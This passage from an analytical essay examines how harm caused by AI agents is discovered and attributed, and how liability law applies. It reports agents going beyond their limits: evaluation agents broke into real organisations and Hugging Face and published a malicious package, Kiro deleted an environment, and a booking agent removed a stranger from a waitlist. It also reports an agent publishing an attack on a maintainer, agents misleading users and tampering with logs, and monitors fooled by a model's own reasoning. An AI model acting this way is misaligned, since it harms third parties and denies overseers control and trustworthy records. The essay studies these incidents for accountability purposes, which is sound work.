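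Khan's case is still a striking example of a hidden error. The Next Web's *Lovable left thousands of projects exposed for 48 days* reports that the application, an educational tool, exposed 18,697 user records, including 4,538 student accounts. The application had more than 100,000 views on Lovable's showcase page. Its access check let anonymous visitors in and blocked logged-in users, yet the report came from Khan, who had gone looking for faults, rather than from a blocked user. Lovable's support staff closed his ticket without replying.

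For most of these applications, the date when data was first exposed is unknown, so the discovery delay is unknown too. It is also unclear how often anyone took the data before the researchers found it exposed. An agent's mistake in a database rule can therefore be known while any harm it caused remains undiscovered. Crane, by contrast, saw the harm first and then worked out the mistake.

Discovery did not lead quickly to a repair either. Palmer told Lovable about the 170 projects on 21 March 2025, and the company confirmed receipt three days later. On 14 April another engineer posted that he had independently found the same problem and collected people's debts and home addresses in 47 minutes. Ten days later Lovable released a security scanner, but according to Palmer it checked only whether access rules existed, not whether they worked, so a customer with a useless rule could have received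 a clean result. Palmer published the flaw on 29 May, 70 days after he first noticed it.

Lovable disputes that the flaw was its own. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), an entry in a Spanish public catalogue of software flaws, records the company's position that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their application's data. This leaves customers to check their applications for flaws, which most of them cannot do. Albergotti quotes Lovable's assurance that it would help keep applications secure "even if you don't know anything about security".

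Palmer and Low worked for Replit, a competitor, so they had a commercial reason to look for faults in Lovable's product. People with no such connection have since found similar exposures at Lovable and other companies. Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) reports that the security firm Red Access found 380,000 publicly accessible applications and other items built with tools from four companies, one of them Replit. About 5,000 contained sensitive corporate data. Some of the tools made an application public unless the user changed a setting.

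The exposures continued into the autumn of 2026. KIberblick's *Lovable-Apps* (2026) describes a study by Crissy Field, a Hamburg security firm, and the German newspaper Handelsblatt. They found 159,041 Lovable projects in a public archive of web pages and examined the 34,545 that used Supabase. Of these, 24,664 sent database entries to visitors who had not logged in. Some of those entries, such as a shop's list of products, were presumably meant for the public. But the entries from 7,403 projects included email addresses, and one forum exposed more than 80,000 user profiles.

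In all these cases, outsiders found the problem by choosing to test someone else's product, much as reporters did with New York's business chatbot. The owners could have run the same scans on their own applications, but they had no reason to because nothing appeared to be wrong.

### Intrusions that sat in storage for months

The longest known delays in these cases come from Anthropic's own tests. The company gives its Claude models exercises with fictional targets to measure how well they can break into computer systems. In four of these exercises, the models entered the systems of real organisations. The models' instructions stated that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the test machines online. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the partner that built the exercises, knew this at the time.

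The dates come from Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and from a later assessment in which Anthropic added the fourth incident.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 enters real outside systems |
| April | The earliest of three further incidents takes place |
| 23 July | Anthropic starts to review its test transcripts and halts all its cybersecurity tests |
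| 24 July | Anthropic identifies the three later incidents |
| 27 July | Anthropic notifies Irregular and begins contacting the three organisations |
| 30 July | Anthropic publishes its account of the three incidents |
| August | Anthropic finds the January incident |

The earliest of the three incidents found in July happened in April and was discovered 85 to 114 days later, depending on the exact day it happened. The January incident was discovered after six to eight months. The victims did not shorten either delay. When Anthropic published its first account, it had managed to reach two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

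Anthropic found the three later incidents within a day of starting to look. For almost all of the delay, the evidence was stored but unread. The company began its review only after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler comments that the party that caused the harm held the main evidence and examined it only because of an unrelated event.

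Each run in these incidents lasted between about 10 and 34 hours of active work, so someone watching would have had time to intervene before it ended. Anthropic did not know that it needed to, and it acknowledges that watching the logs in real time would have helped to expose the problem sooner. PocketOS, by contrast, discovered its deletion promptly but had no time to prevent it.

The review used an AI agent to search 141,006 test runs in which Anthropic believed a model could have reached the internet. It initially missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access. Anthropic came across them in August while gathering material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and found the January incident in them.

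Anthropic then searched a much larger set of about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, about 2%, for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This is reassuring, but four known cases are a small test of a filter that discarded 98% of the transcripts, and the first review had also seemed thorough until someone found what it had left out.

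Automated monitoring would have shortened some of the delays, but not all. Anthropic tested its newer monitors on the incidents and found that those designed to block actions as they happen reliably caught this kind of behaviour. Other monitors, which read a model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed one incident. The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, which led the monitor to the same conclusion, although Anthropic now thinks the model disregarded strong evidence that it was not. Reading transcripts is therefore a weaker check if the reader accepts the agent's description of what it is doing.

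### A package removed within an hour

An automatic defence had already responded to the incident that those monitors would have missed. Claude Mythos 5 had published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry from which most people install Python software, and PyPI's security systems removed it after roughly an hour. By then 15 real systems had installed the package. One belonged to a security company, and the model used information from that system to get further into the company's systems.

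How long discovery took depends on what counts as discovery. Software flagged the package as harmful within about an hour, but nobody connected it to an Anthropic test until the review in July. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic is second major AI company* reports that neither Anthropic nor the targeted companies had discovered the intrusions before that week.

Removing the package protected anyone who might have installed it later, but not the security company, because the model already had what it needed. PyPI also had little reason to suspect an AI agent, since a malicious package looks much the same whether a person or an agent uploads it. Avianca's lawyers, by contrast, knew whose brief had cited the cases they could not find.

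### What METR's catalogue contains

The Claude models did not try to hide what they had done, and Anthropic's stored transcripts were intact. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* suggests that this is usual, at least among cases that have come to light. It lists 44 incidents in which an agent acted in ways clearly against its user's intention. METR scored each for overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task) and deception (what it did to avoid detection or conceal its actions).

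Of the 44 incidents, 25 involved both overreach and deception. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer inspection. But no agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs. METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every incident if somebody had applied it.

The incidents are not a random sample. METR collected them for a report on the risks from advanced AI, covering February and March 2026, and has added others since. They came from three places:

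- METR's own tests of models' abilities supplied 18. METR found more than 100 solutions that it considered cheating and kept the ones that seemed most interesting after a quick review.
- Public documents supplied 24, most of them probably from real use. An AI agent searched for them, and METR kept those with enough detail. Anthropic's published reports on its models accounted for 21 and an OpenAI blog post for three.
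- Companies taking part in METR's assessment supplied two anonymously.

METR left out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. A Claude model did the final scoring, and METR warns that the public descriptions were often too brief to interpret with confidence.

The large share from Anthropic reflects how much Anthropic publishes and is not evidence that its models misbehave more than others. The selection also weakens the finding about logs, because an agent that had erased its traces would have been much less likely to appear in a catalogue of this kind. METR says it cannot rule out far more serious incidents that companies failed to catch or chose not to report.

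This problem affects the finding about deception less, because 25 cases are enough to show that deception happens. An agent may mislead a user who relies on its account of what it did, as Lemkin was misled about the rollback, while the log still contains its actual actions. METR's conclusion also depends on someone reading that log. Anthropic had a record of its January incident for more than half a year before anyone recognised what was in it.

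The catalogue covers deliberate overreach, so it is less informative about ordinary mistakes. An agent that omits an access rule by mistake has not defied its user or concealed anything. A monitor looking for misconduct could read the entire log of an agent building a Lovable application and find nothing suspicious.

### How the delays compare with those for chatbots

The time taken to discover harm varies at least as much across the agent cases as across the chatbot cases. The last column of the table shows whether someone watching could have stopped the agent before the harm was complete.

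| Case | Discovery delay | Discoverer | Time to stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | At most 10 minutes | The founder | Almost none: nine seconds |
| Replit | Probably hours | The user | Unknown |
| Lovable, 170 projects | Unknown | Employees of a competitor | Yes, before publication |
| Claude, earliest of the three found in July | 85 to 114 days | Anthropic | Yes, the run took hours |
| Claude, January | Six to eight months | Anthropic, after its first search missed it | Yes, the run took hours |

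The hidden agent incidents took about as long to discover as the chatbot errors that were found late, such as Deloitte's invented references in Newfoundland and Labrador, which took six months. But the agent incidents escaped notice in somewhat different ways.

An agent may act without anyone reading its output. During the Claude tests, the models alternated between written reasoning and actions with no human in between. Wang and colleagues describe a user who asked an agent called Claude Cowork to tidy a computer desktop. The user could not see which files it was removing until a folder with about 15 years of family photographs had disappeared. How much the lack of a reader matters depends on whether that person would have been more careful than LoDuca, who signed his colleague's filing without looking up the cases.

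The people harmed may also not know that an AI system was involved. Wang and colleagues describe an Amazon coding agent called Kiro, which took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. The service's customers could see the outage but had never dealt with the agent. The victim of an intrusion may not even know that anything has happened. The two organisations Anthropic reached had noticed nothing, whereas a waiter who loses tips because of a chatbot's advice has less money and may ask why.

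Chatbots and agents can both give misleading reports, but an agent's are harder to check. A chatbot's user sees everything it produced, so someone who doubts an answer can check it directly. An agent may change a database or build an application, and its user may see only a summary. To find out whether the summary is wrong, the user has to inspect the work itself, and people often use agents to avoid that effort.

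Harm done by agents is easier to discover than harm done by chatbots, mainly because stored transcripts record it. AI companies can keep chatbot conversations too, but a conversation normally ends before the harm begins, as with the misled voters whom nobody could identify. An agent's transcript includes the harmful act and often identifies the affected system. Anthropic could therefore search for intrusions months after they happened and begin contacting the victims three days after finding them.

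Only those who hold the transcripts have this advantage. The organisations whose systems the Claude models entered had only their own logs. Lowenstein Sandler advises companies to ask whether they could use their logs to tell an AI agent from routine automated traffic.

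## Tracing harm to an agent and to the people responsible for it

In July 2026 Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models, could tell that an AI agent had broken into its systems, but not whose agent it was. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an autonomous system that carried out many thousands of actions as it moved through the company's servers over a weekend. By the time of publication, the company had removed the intruder and replaced the stolen login details, but it still did not know whether the agent ran on a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or on a model that anyone can download. According to The Decoder, the company had already contacted the FBI.

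### How two companies found they had the same incident

The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was running ExploitGym, a test of how well models exploit security flaws, in an environment that was supposed to have no open route to the internet. The dates below come from Hugging Face's disclosure and a later technical report by OpenAI.

| July 2026 | At Hugging Face | At OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | | Agents reach the internet through a flaw in Artifactory, a program that supplies them with software packages |
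| 10 | | An agent finds 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and shares them with other agents |
| 11–13 | Agents run commands on its servers and download private code | Nobody notices |
| 16 | Discloses the intrusion | |
| 17 | | Contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the breach affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 | | A monitoring tool flags unusual activity on OpenAI's own network; staff see no link to Hugging Face |
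| 20 | Confirms that it has already replaced two of the credentials OpenAI found | Finds Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and blocks the test |
| 21 | | Discloses its models' part in the breach |

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion at most four days after the agents ran their first command on its servers. Finding out whose agents they were took until 20 July, nine days after that command.

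Hugging Face's log of more than 17,000 events showed much about the intruder's methods but did not identify the agent's owner. Fortune (2026) reports that most of the actions failed and that the agent ran every destructive cloud command in a mode that only simulates the result. Commercial AI models refused to process the attack commands in the log, so Hugging Face had to analyse it with a Chinese model, GLM-5.2, on its own machines.

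OpenAI had the agents' records, but nobody there was looking for an attack on Hugging Face. The two companies connected their investigations only when OpenAI staff found the credentials and contacted Hugging Face. Hugging Face then reported that its evidence included the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory server and an outside storage account that OpenAI had also found.

OpenAI made the connection partly by luck. The alert on 19 July concerned agents' attacks on OpenAI's own infrastructure, and those attacks had contributed nothing to the breach at Hugging Face. Staff had also seen earlier warnings. In late May an internal team noticed agents leaving each other messages in Artifactory and reaching the internet. On 27 June responders traced suspicious activity to ExploitGym and advised that the run could continue. A week later Artifactory crashed, and staff found that someone or something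 had taken administrator control of it. They took that copy of Artifactory offline and resumed security tests on 7 July, the day before agents got out again. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered a faster response.

Several agents carried out the breach. One found the credentials, others used them, and agents running on two different models executed commands on Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI was running all of them, so the number of agents involved hardly affects who is responsible. It would matter a great deal if agents run by several operators had pooled stolen credentials in the same way.

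### An operator who stayed anonymous

OpenAI identified itself within a day of making the connection, but the operator of an agent that attacked a programmer's reputation in February 2026 has never given their name.

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, describes how Shambaugh rejected a code change from an account called crabby-rathbun. The account evidently belonged to an agent built with OpenClaw, the program behind the deleted emails at Meta. The agent replied with a link to a blog post accusing him of prejudice. The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents* reports that the agent had searched his past contributions for signs of hypocrisy. It was still active, and nobody had claimed it. There was no discovery delay because the agent had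 sent Shambaugh the post, but he did not know whom to complain to.

The operator eventually wrote anonymously to explain. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, on Shambaugh's own site, The Shamblog, reproduces the explanation. The agent, which went by MJ Rathbun, was a "social experiment" in fixing bugs in scientific software. The operator supervised it with replies of five to ten words and had not read the attack before it appeared. The agent used models from several companies, so no single company could see everything it did. The operator did not explain why the agent kept running for six days after the attack.

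Shambaugh cannot check any of this, because he has no record of the agent's activity beyond what it did on GitHub, the site where programmers share code. He gives his own odds on who wrote the post:

- 75% that the agent wrote it without instruction or approval. It worked for 59 hours without a break and published long posts faster than a person could have written them.
- 20% that the operator ordered or approved it. The operator could have sent messages throughout those hours, and may have invented the explanation.
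- 5% that there was no agent, only a person pretending to be one.

The operator's statement doesn't settle the matter. As written, one sentence in it is an admission that the operator told the agent what to say, though the context suggests that the word "not" is missing.

It is also unclear who wrote the agent's instructions. A file describing its personality told it that it was a "scientific programming God" and should not back down. Some lines contain spelling mistakes that look human, and others read like AI text. The agent could edit the file, and the operator claims not to know when the line about not backing down appeared. If the agent wrote that line, the operator is at fault for leaving the agent unsupervised rather than for making it combative.

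In the two versions of events that Shambaugh considers more likely, a person started the agent and could have stopped it. A legal claim would still need that person's name. Shambaugh found clues to the operator's location but decided not to publish them to avoid starting a witch hunt.

### Matching what victims see with what AI companies log

In *Who Owns This Agent?*, Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) call this problem agent attribution, meaning working out from an agent's behaviour who deployed it. Using Hugging Face as their example, they explain that it is difficult because the evidence is split between the victim and the AI company that supplies the model. The victim sees what the agent does but not which account pays for its model. The company logs each account's use, but it does not see what the agent does outside its systems and cannot tell which of its many sessions a victim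 is complaining about.

They accept that human attackers create the same difficulty and that investigators can already solve individual cases with platform records and court orders. They worry that agents will cause incidents faster than anyone can investigate them one at a time.

Their solution is to put something distinctive in front of the agent and look for it in the AI companies' logs. It works in four steps:

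1. An authorised body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, places a signal called a canary where the agent will read it.
2. It notes when the agent reads the canary.
3. It asks each AI company to search the sessions that were active around that time.
4. A company that finds a match can warn or suspend the account, or pass the details on through legal channels.

The simplest canary is a unique string, such as an invented reference number in a message to customer support. When the agent passed text to the model unaltered, the researchers recovered every reference code they had put into conversations. But an operator who wants to hide can remove the exact string by having another program reword everything before the model sees it.

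For such operators they use properties that survive rewording, such as a caller's anger or the layout of a web page. Each is too common to identify a session, so the authority secretly picks a combination. Suppose it chooses a set K of k properties from a list of n, and the company's software detects a set F in some session. The session counts as a match if

$$|F \cap K| \;\geq\; m$$

where m is a threshold. In the test on conversations, n was 30, k was 5 and m was 3. An operator could therefore escape by removing any three of the five chosen properties. Without knowing which five they were, the operator would have to remove 28 of the 30 to be certain.

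The researchers tried this on web pages, on conversations and on an agent solving hacking exercises. The table gives the share of marked sessions they found and, in the last column, the share of unmarked sessions that matched by mistake. "Targeted rewriting" means the operator knows the whole list of properties and rewrites any that appear.

| Setting | Threshold | No evasion | General rewording | Targeted rewriting | False matches |
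|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Hacking exercises | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

Targeted rewriting defeats the method in most conversations at this setting. With nine properties instead of five, the authority still found 84.7% of the rewritten conversations. The rewriting also doubled the messages' length and lost more than a quarter of their names and numbers, which would make the agent worse at its job.

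False matches are a more serious limitation. If 10,000 conversations were active at the relevant time, a false-match rate of 1.5% would flag about 150 wrong conversations alongside the right one. A stricter threshold of six out of nine cuts that to about 20 but misses a fifth of the marked conversations. Chocron and colleagues intend the result as a shortlist for someone to review, and an AI company that suspended every account on it would punish mostly innocent customers.

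The tests also did not closely match real use. The conversations were synthetic, there were only fifteen hacking exercises, and no AI company searched its real logs. In two of the three settings, the marked examples were longer than the unmarked ones, which may have made them easier to detect.

The method might have helped Shambaugh. MJ Rathbun read comments on GitHub, so GitHub could have put a code in one. Switching between AI companies would not have hidden the operator if all of them had agreed to search, because the company whose model processed that comment would have had the code in its logs. Hugging Face might not have needed to plant anything, since Chocron and colleagues note that any long enough string will do if it is unique among what agents read at that time. It could have sent AI companies an unusual file name from its own servers. OpenAI would have found the name only if it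 had searched its internal tests as well as its customers' accounts. If the intruder had run a downloaded model on its own machines, as Hugging Face thought possible, no AI company would have had the name in its logs.

### Amazon's explanation of the Kiro outage

Even when everyone knows whose agent was involved, they may disagree about whether to blame the agent or the way someone set it up. Amazon has never denied that its coding agent, Kiro, played a part in the December 2025 outage at its cloud business, AWS. According to a Financial Times report summarised by Reuters, engineers had let Kiro make certain changes, and it decided to "delete and recreate the environment". TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* quotes one of the newspaper's unnamed sources, who said the engineers had let the agent work "without intervention" and called the result "entirely foreseeable".

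Amazon published a rebuttal that blamed user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and denied that AI was the cause. The role (set of permissions) in use was wrongly configured, and Amazon argued that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It added that the outage affected one cost-tracking service in one of 39 regions and that no customer had enquired about it. Gizmodo reports that Amazon called the involvement of AI tools a "coincidence".

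These accounts disagree less than they seem to, because the deletion required both a permission that allowed it and a decision to use that permission. Tighter permissions would have stopped Kiro, but an engineer with Kiro's permissions might have fixed the fault without deleting anything. Amazon's argument shows that a person could have caused the outage, but not that a person would have been as likely to. Testing that would require comparing how often Kiro and human engineers delete an environment when they have the same fault to fix and the same access. AWS wrote an internal report on the cause, but TechRadar reports that AWS never published it.

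After the outage, Amazon began requiring a colleague to review access to live systems. This is a sensible precaution whichever explanation is right.

Amazon sells Kiro, so it had a commercial reason to prefer "user error". The label did not affect who bore the cost, because Amazon had built, offered and run the agent itself. The label would matter more if Kiro had caused the same outage at a customer's company. Attributing the outage to "misconfigured access controls" would then blame the customer, much as Lovable holds its customers responsible for protecting their applications' data.

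### Why Anthropic changed its explanation

Anthropic at first gave a similar account of its models' intrusions into real organisations during security tests, judging them in July 2026 to be "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software around a model, and an alignment failure is the model itself behaving in ways its makers did not want. The prompts had told the models that they had no internet access, so it seemed reasonable for them to think real systems were part of the exercise.

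In September Anthropic revised this judgement. It now attributes the intrusions partly to the models' biased reasoning, which favoured evidence that justified carrying on, and partly to their recklessness in pursuing the task. It also regrets using what the models wrote to make strong claims about what they believed.

The change rested largely on experiments with the stored transcripts. Researchers restarted a model from some point in the incident, changed the evidence it saw and checked whether it acted differently. They were most concerned about Claude Mythos 5, the model behind the malicious package on PyPI. Clearer signs that the systems were real made it more likely to mention possible harm, but didn't meaningfully change what it did until the evidence was unambiguous, when it stopped. The researchers also showed fresh copies of the model the same computer output without the earlier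 transcript, and these copies were much more likely to recognise a real system.

The other models failed differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often, so better instructions might have prevented some of the harm. An internal research model had stopped on its own when it realised that its target was real, which Anthropic took as an encouraging sign in July. But in most of the reruns the model carried on, so its original decision to stop may have been luck.

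Anthropic still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the test machines had been offline, as intended. Leaving them online was an operational failure, but disconnecting them would not make the models less reckless elsewhere. In a simulated version of one incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. The set-up was the same for all three, so the difference must come from the models. The argument about Kiro lacks this kind of comparison. However, the newer models always wrote that they were in a simulation before doing harm, which was true in this case.

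### The stranger on the gym waiting list

Whether an agent or its set-up was at fault affects which company or person an injured party might sue. Some of the people agents harm have never dealt with any of the companies or people they might sue. In one such case, which the AI Incident Database's *Gym members* dates to 30 April 2026, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 was trying to book gym classes for its user when it discovered flaws in the booking software. The agent removed another customer from a waiting list, according to ASD (2026), the Australian government's signals intelligence and cyber security agency. The user had not explicitly approved this, and the agent could not reverse it.

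The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist* reports that the software stopped customers from booking or joining a list in another customer's name but did not run the same check on cancellations. The stranger appears in the record only as a user number, and nobody told them what had happened.

The reasoning that made Air Canada liable to Jake Moffatt mostly doesn't apply here. Moffatt's claim depended on having relied on a misleading statement when buying from the airline. Nobody told the stranger anything, and the stranger had bought nothing from the agent's user or Anthropic.

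Rivers's wider point, that a company is responsible for everything on its own website, would help the stranger only against the gym. The stranger was the gym's customer, and the gym's booking system dropped them from the list. The gym would therefore be the easiest party to pursue, even though it neither chose the agent nor started it.

Rivers also refused to treat the chatbot as separate from the airline, and this does carry over to the agent's user. The user could not escape liability merely by saying that the agent had acted alone. But to get compensation, the stranger would still have to show that the user had done something wrong.

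A lost place in a gym class is not worth suing over. But suppose a hospital's booking system had the same flaw, and an agent told to find its user an earlier appointment removed another patient, who then became seriously ill while waiting. The patient might sue any of four parties.

| Defendant | Basis for a claim | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital | It owed the patient care and used flawed software | It may have had no reason to know of the flaw |
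| Booking software company | It left out the check | It had no contract with the patient |
| The agent's user | The user set the agent running | The user may not have foreseen anything like this |
| The model's developer | It built a model that exploited the flaw | The patient would need technical evidence of a defect |

The patient might well recover damages from one of the four parties, but would first have to learn that an AI agent was involved, and each party could blame the other three.

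### Whether existing law is enough

The argument that existing law can handle these cases starts from the legal meaning of "agent". In American common law, agency is a relationship in which one person agrees to act on another's behalf and under their control. Software can't agree to anything, so it isn't an agent in this sense, and whoever uses it is acting through a tool. Courts already hold companies to what their computers do, as in the 1972 decision about an insurance renewal that Barry Sookman cites.

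The Next Web's *Told to book a gym class, an AI agent hacked the website* says the waiting-list case falls into something of a legal vacuum. It quotes technology lawyer Hayden Delaney, who points out that "only a legal person can be liable at law". But his point can equally support the opposite conclusion, because if the software cannot be liable, a court has to look for a person or company that can.

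Negligence law gives the court a flexible way to hold people responsible for harm an agent causes. A judge can consider whether an operator gave an agent too much access, ignored warnings or failed to supervise it. When MJ Rathbun told its operator about comments on its work, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me", and a claimant's lawyer could use those replies as evidence. A claimant against OpenAI could point to the alert of 27 June, after which staff let the test continue.

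Product law is also expanding to cover software. In the Character.AI case in May 2025, Judge Conway allowed claims that treated the app as a defective product, as long as they concerned its design rather than the ideas its chatbots expressed. A new European Union directive makes producers liable for defective software without proof of negligence, and is due to apply to products sold after 9 December 2026. Under the directive, judges may presume a defect if technical complexity makes it too hard to prove.

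Since 1 January 2026, a California law known as AB 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This makes a general rule of Rivers's refusal to treat the chatbot as a separate entity. Defendants can still raise other defences, including that nobody could have foreseen the harm or that someone else was at fault.

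The case for a liability gap is strongest when the operator has been careful. An employer normally has to pay for harm that an employee negligently causes at work, even if the employer chose and supervised that employee well. But this liability depends on the employee having committed a wrong, which an AI agent can't do in law. If an operator picks a reputable agent, limits its access sensibly and checks its work, and the agent still causes harm, the victim may get nothing where an employee's victim would have been paid. AB 316 does not close this gap, because a careful operator can defend itself without blaming the AI's autonomy.

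Legislators could close this gap by treating an agent's act as if it were an employee's. Courts would then need a standard of reasonable behaviour for software. They might ask what a competent person would have done with the same access, but that test would work poorly where an agent works much faster than any person or makes mistakes that no person would.

Laws that depend on intention create another gap. American computer crime law, for example, generally punishes people who knowingly or intentionally access a system without permission. OpenAI describes its agents' actions as unintended, and there is no sign that anyone there wanted them to attack Hugging Face. The same problem had already arisen with chatbots when German prosecutors rejected Martin Bernklau's complaint because no real person had made the accusations against him. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Raising New Questions of Fraud and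 Privacy Liability* (2026) observed in February that courts are only beginning to decide who is responsible for agents under statutes written decades before agents existed.

The law also does not cover some losses. The European directive covers injury, damage to property and the loss of private data, but not the loss of data used for business, so it would not help a company like PocketOS, whose customer bookings disappeared.

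Much of this disagreement is about how often each kind of case will arise. Existing law looks adequate where a known operator was careless and the victim suffered a loss a court can measure, as might be true of the Hugging Face breach. If most serious harm comes from such operators, new rules would add little. New rules would matter more if agents often do damage that reasonable precautions would not have prevented. Anthropic's results suggest this can't be ruled out, since the company did not know before the incidents how recklessly Mythos 5 could behave. Neither view helps a victim like Shambaugh, who does not know whom to sue.

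### How these disputes differ from those about chatbots

People harmed by chatbots' errors usually knew whom to approach, even when they did not know whether AI was involved, because a lawyer had signed the brief or a company owned the website where the error appeared. An agent, however, can act in public for days without anyone being named as responsible for it.

404 Media reports that the technology magazine Ars Technica withdrew an article about the attack on Shambaugh because it contained quotations fabricated by AI. The magazine had published the article under its own name, so readers knew who was responsible for the mistake. The person behind MJ Rathbun, the agent that attacked Shambaugh, remains anonymous.

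Chatbot disputes also seldom depended on whether the system or its set-up was at fault, because a lawyer who signed a filing was responsible for it. No equivalent to that signature makes anyone responsible for an agent's actions on someone else's computer.

When an agent's records survive, though, they can reveal more than a lawyer's account of a false citation. Rudy Renfer did not admit using AI until he was under oath, and the Nebraska lawyer in *State v. Smith* could not explain the false citations. OpenAI, by contrast, could work out when one of its agents found the 14 credentials and how others then used them. Anthropic could restart a model just before a decision and change a single fact to see how it affected the decision.

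Anthropic found that an agent's written reasons are weaker evidence than the record of its actions. That record is reliable only if it is protected from tampering. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that agents in the Hugging Face incident tried to tamper with logs while cheating on their test. Investigators therefore need copies of the logs that the agent cannot reach, and the victim needs access to those copies.

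## What incident records show when chatbots and agents are compared

PocketOS, Deloitte and the Claude intrusions are known in detail because someone noticed them and wrote about them. These few cases can't show whether agents' errors usually stay hidden longer than chatbots'. Two studies from autumn 2026 each counted hundreds of incidents, but neither measured how long discovery took, and their percentages are easy to misread.

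### How Wang and colleagues chose 695 incidents

Wang and colleagues began with two public collections, the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, which together held 3,754 records on 17 June 2026. They searched for the names of 98 products, for an "agentic" tag, and for the words "agent" and "bot" in titles. Their broad definition of an agent includes chatbots such as Bing Chat and the characters on Character.AI.

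The search produced 950 candidates after duplicates were removed. Checking each one against the news reports behind it ruled out 255, leaving 695. In the excluded cases, the system was not an agent, nothing had gone wrong, or the failure did not arise between the system and the people dealing with it.

A check of 280 randomly chosen records that the search had passed over found 23 that belonged in the study. At that rate, the study is missing about 230 incidents, a quarter of all those that qualify. These omissions hardly matter for the study's main purpose, which is to list the ways agents fail, because all 23 fit existing categories. They matter more for the study's percentages, because nobody knows whether the missing incidents resemble the included ones.

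The researchers then sorted the incidents by autonomy, which was low if the user was involved in each contribution the system made, and high if the system took the lead and the user only delegated the task, approved proposals or observed the results. They also assigned each incident to one or more of 12 kinds of failure. Two researchers coded 139 incidents independently to check their agreement. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.95 on autonomy, 0.80 on whether a failure went undetected and 0.79 on whether anyone could repair it.

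They classed 453 incidents (65%) as low autonomy and 242 (35%) as high. The table shows the four kinds of failure that concern noticing, stopping and repairing an error, and gives each count as a share of all incidents at that autonomy level.

| Kind of failure | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody notices the error before it affects later actions or people | 114 (25%) | 38 (16%) |
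| People can see the failure but have no real chance to stop it | 6 (1%) | 54 (22%) |
| Someone tries to stop the system or hand over to a person, and fails | 25 (6%) | 17 (7%) |
| Nobody can undo or put right the harm | 22 (5%) | 20 (8%) |

Taken at face value, these figures suggest that people notice agents' errors more often than chatbots', but too late to stop them. Wang and colleagues draw no inference from the differences, because their collection reflects which failures someone documented publicly, not how often each kind happens. They do note that the concentration of unstoppable failures at high autonomy fits the mechanism they describe. The gap in unstoppable failures, 22% against 1%, is much harder to attribute to selective reporting than the other differences, although an agent wiping a database in nine seconds is also the sort of failure that makes news.

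The figures for undetected errors are weaker evidence. The category doesn't record how long an error lasted, so one noticed an hour after it did damage counts the same as one that lasted a year. The shares also depend on the other incidents in each autonomy band. A run of news stories about deleted databases would lower the share of undetected errors at high autonomy even if those errors were as common as before.

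### Where "Sam" belongs

Low and high autonomy do not correspond exactly to chatbots and agents. Wang and colleagues count Cursor's "Sam" as high autonomy, presumably because it answered customers without an employee's involvement. But Sam only wrote emails, and customers decided whether to cancel, so Sam was a chatbot if the test is who takes the action. Wang and colleagues also list GitHub Copilot as high autonomy, in a case about code suggestions that a developer chooses whether to accept.

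The low band includes an Amazon Alexa speaker that recorded a couple's private conversation and sent it to the husband's employee, even though this was an action and not advice. Tesla's Autopilot is in the high band, though it has little in common with a language model.

The two researchers agreed almost perfectly when they coded the incidents for autonomy, which shows that the coding was not careless. But a system can do a great deal on its own and still produce only text. Comparing chatbots with agents would require sorting the 695 incidents again by whether a person read the output and acted on it.

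Two autonomy bands are also too few to capture how people share work with an agent. Anthropic has used a finer measure for coding sessions, in which a classifier lists the meaningful decisions and attributes each one to the user or to Claude. On average, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. Such a session could be classed as low or high autonomy, depending on which decisions one counts. However, the measure requires a transcript, which news reports seldom include.

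### The Agent Incident Registry

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) describes a catalogue built specifically for agents. Kumar and colleagues searched 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, company disclosures, academic demonstrations, press reports and court records. After merging duplicates, they had 487 records of events that became public between 2022 and 5 September 2026. Each record is based on a quotation from a source and has a label for who or what acted.

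| Causal role | Records | Records with real harm |
|---|---|---|
| The agent acted | 380 | 124 (33%) |
| The AI system was the target | 69 | 29 (42%) |
| A human acted on the system's output | 36 | 31 (86%) |
| Someone only drew a response from the system | 2 | 0 |

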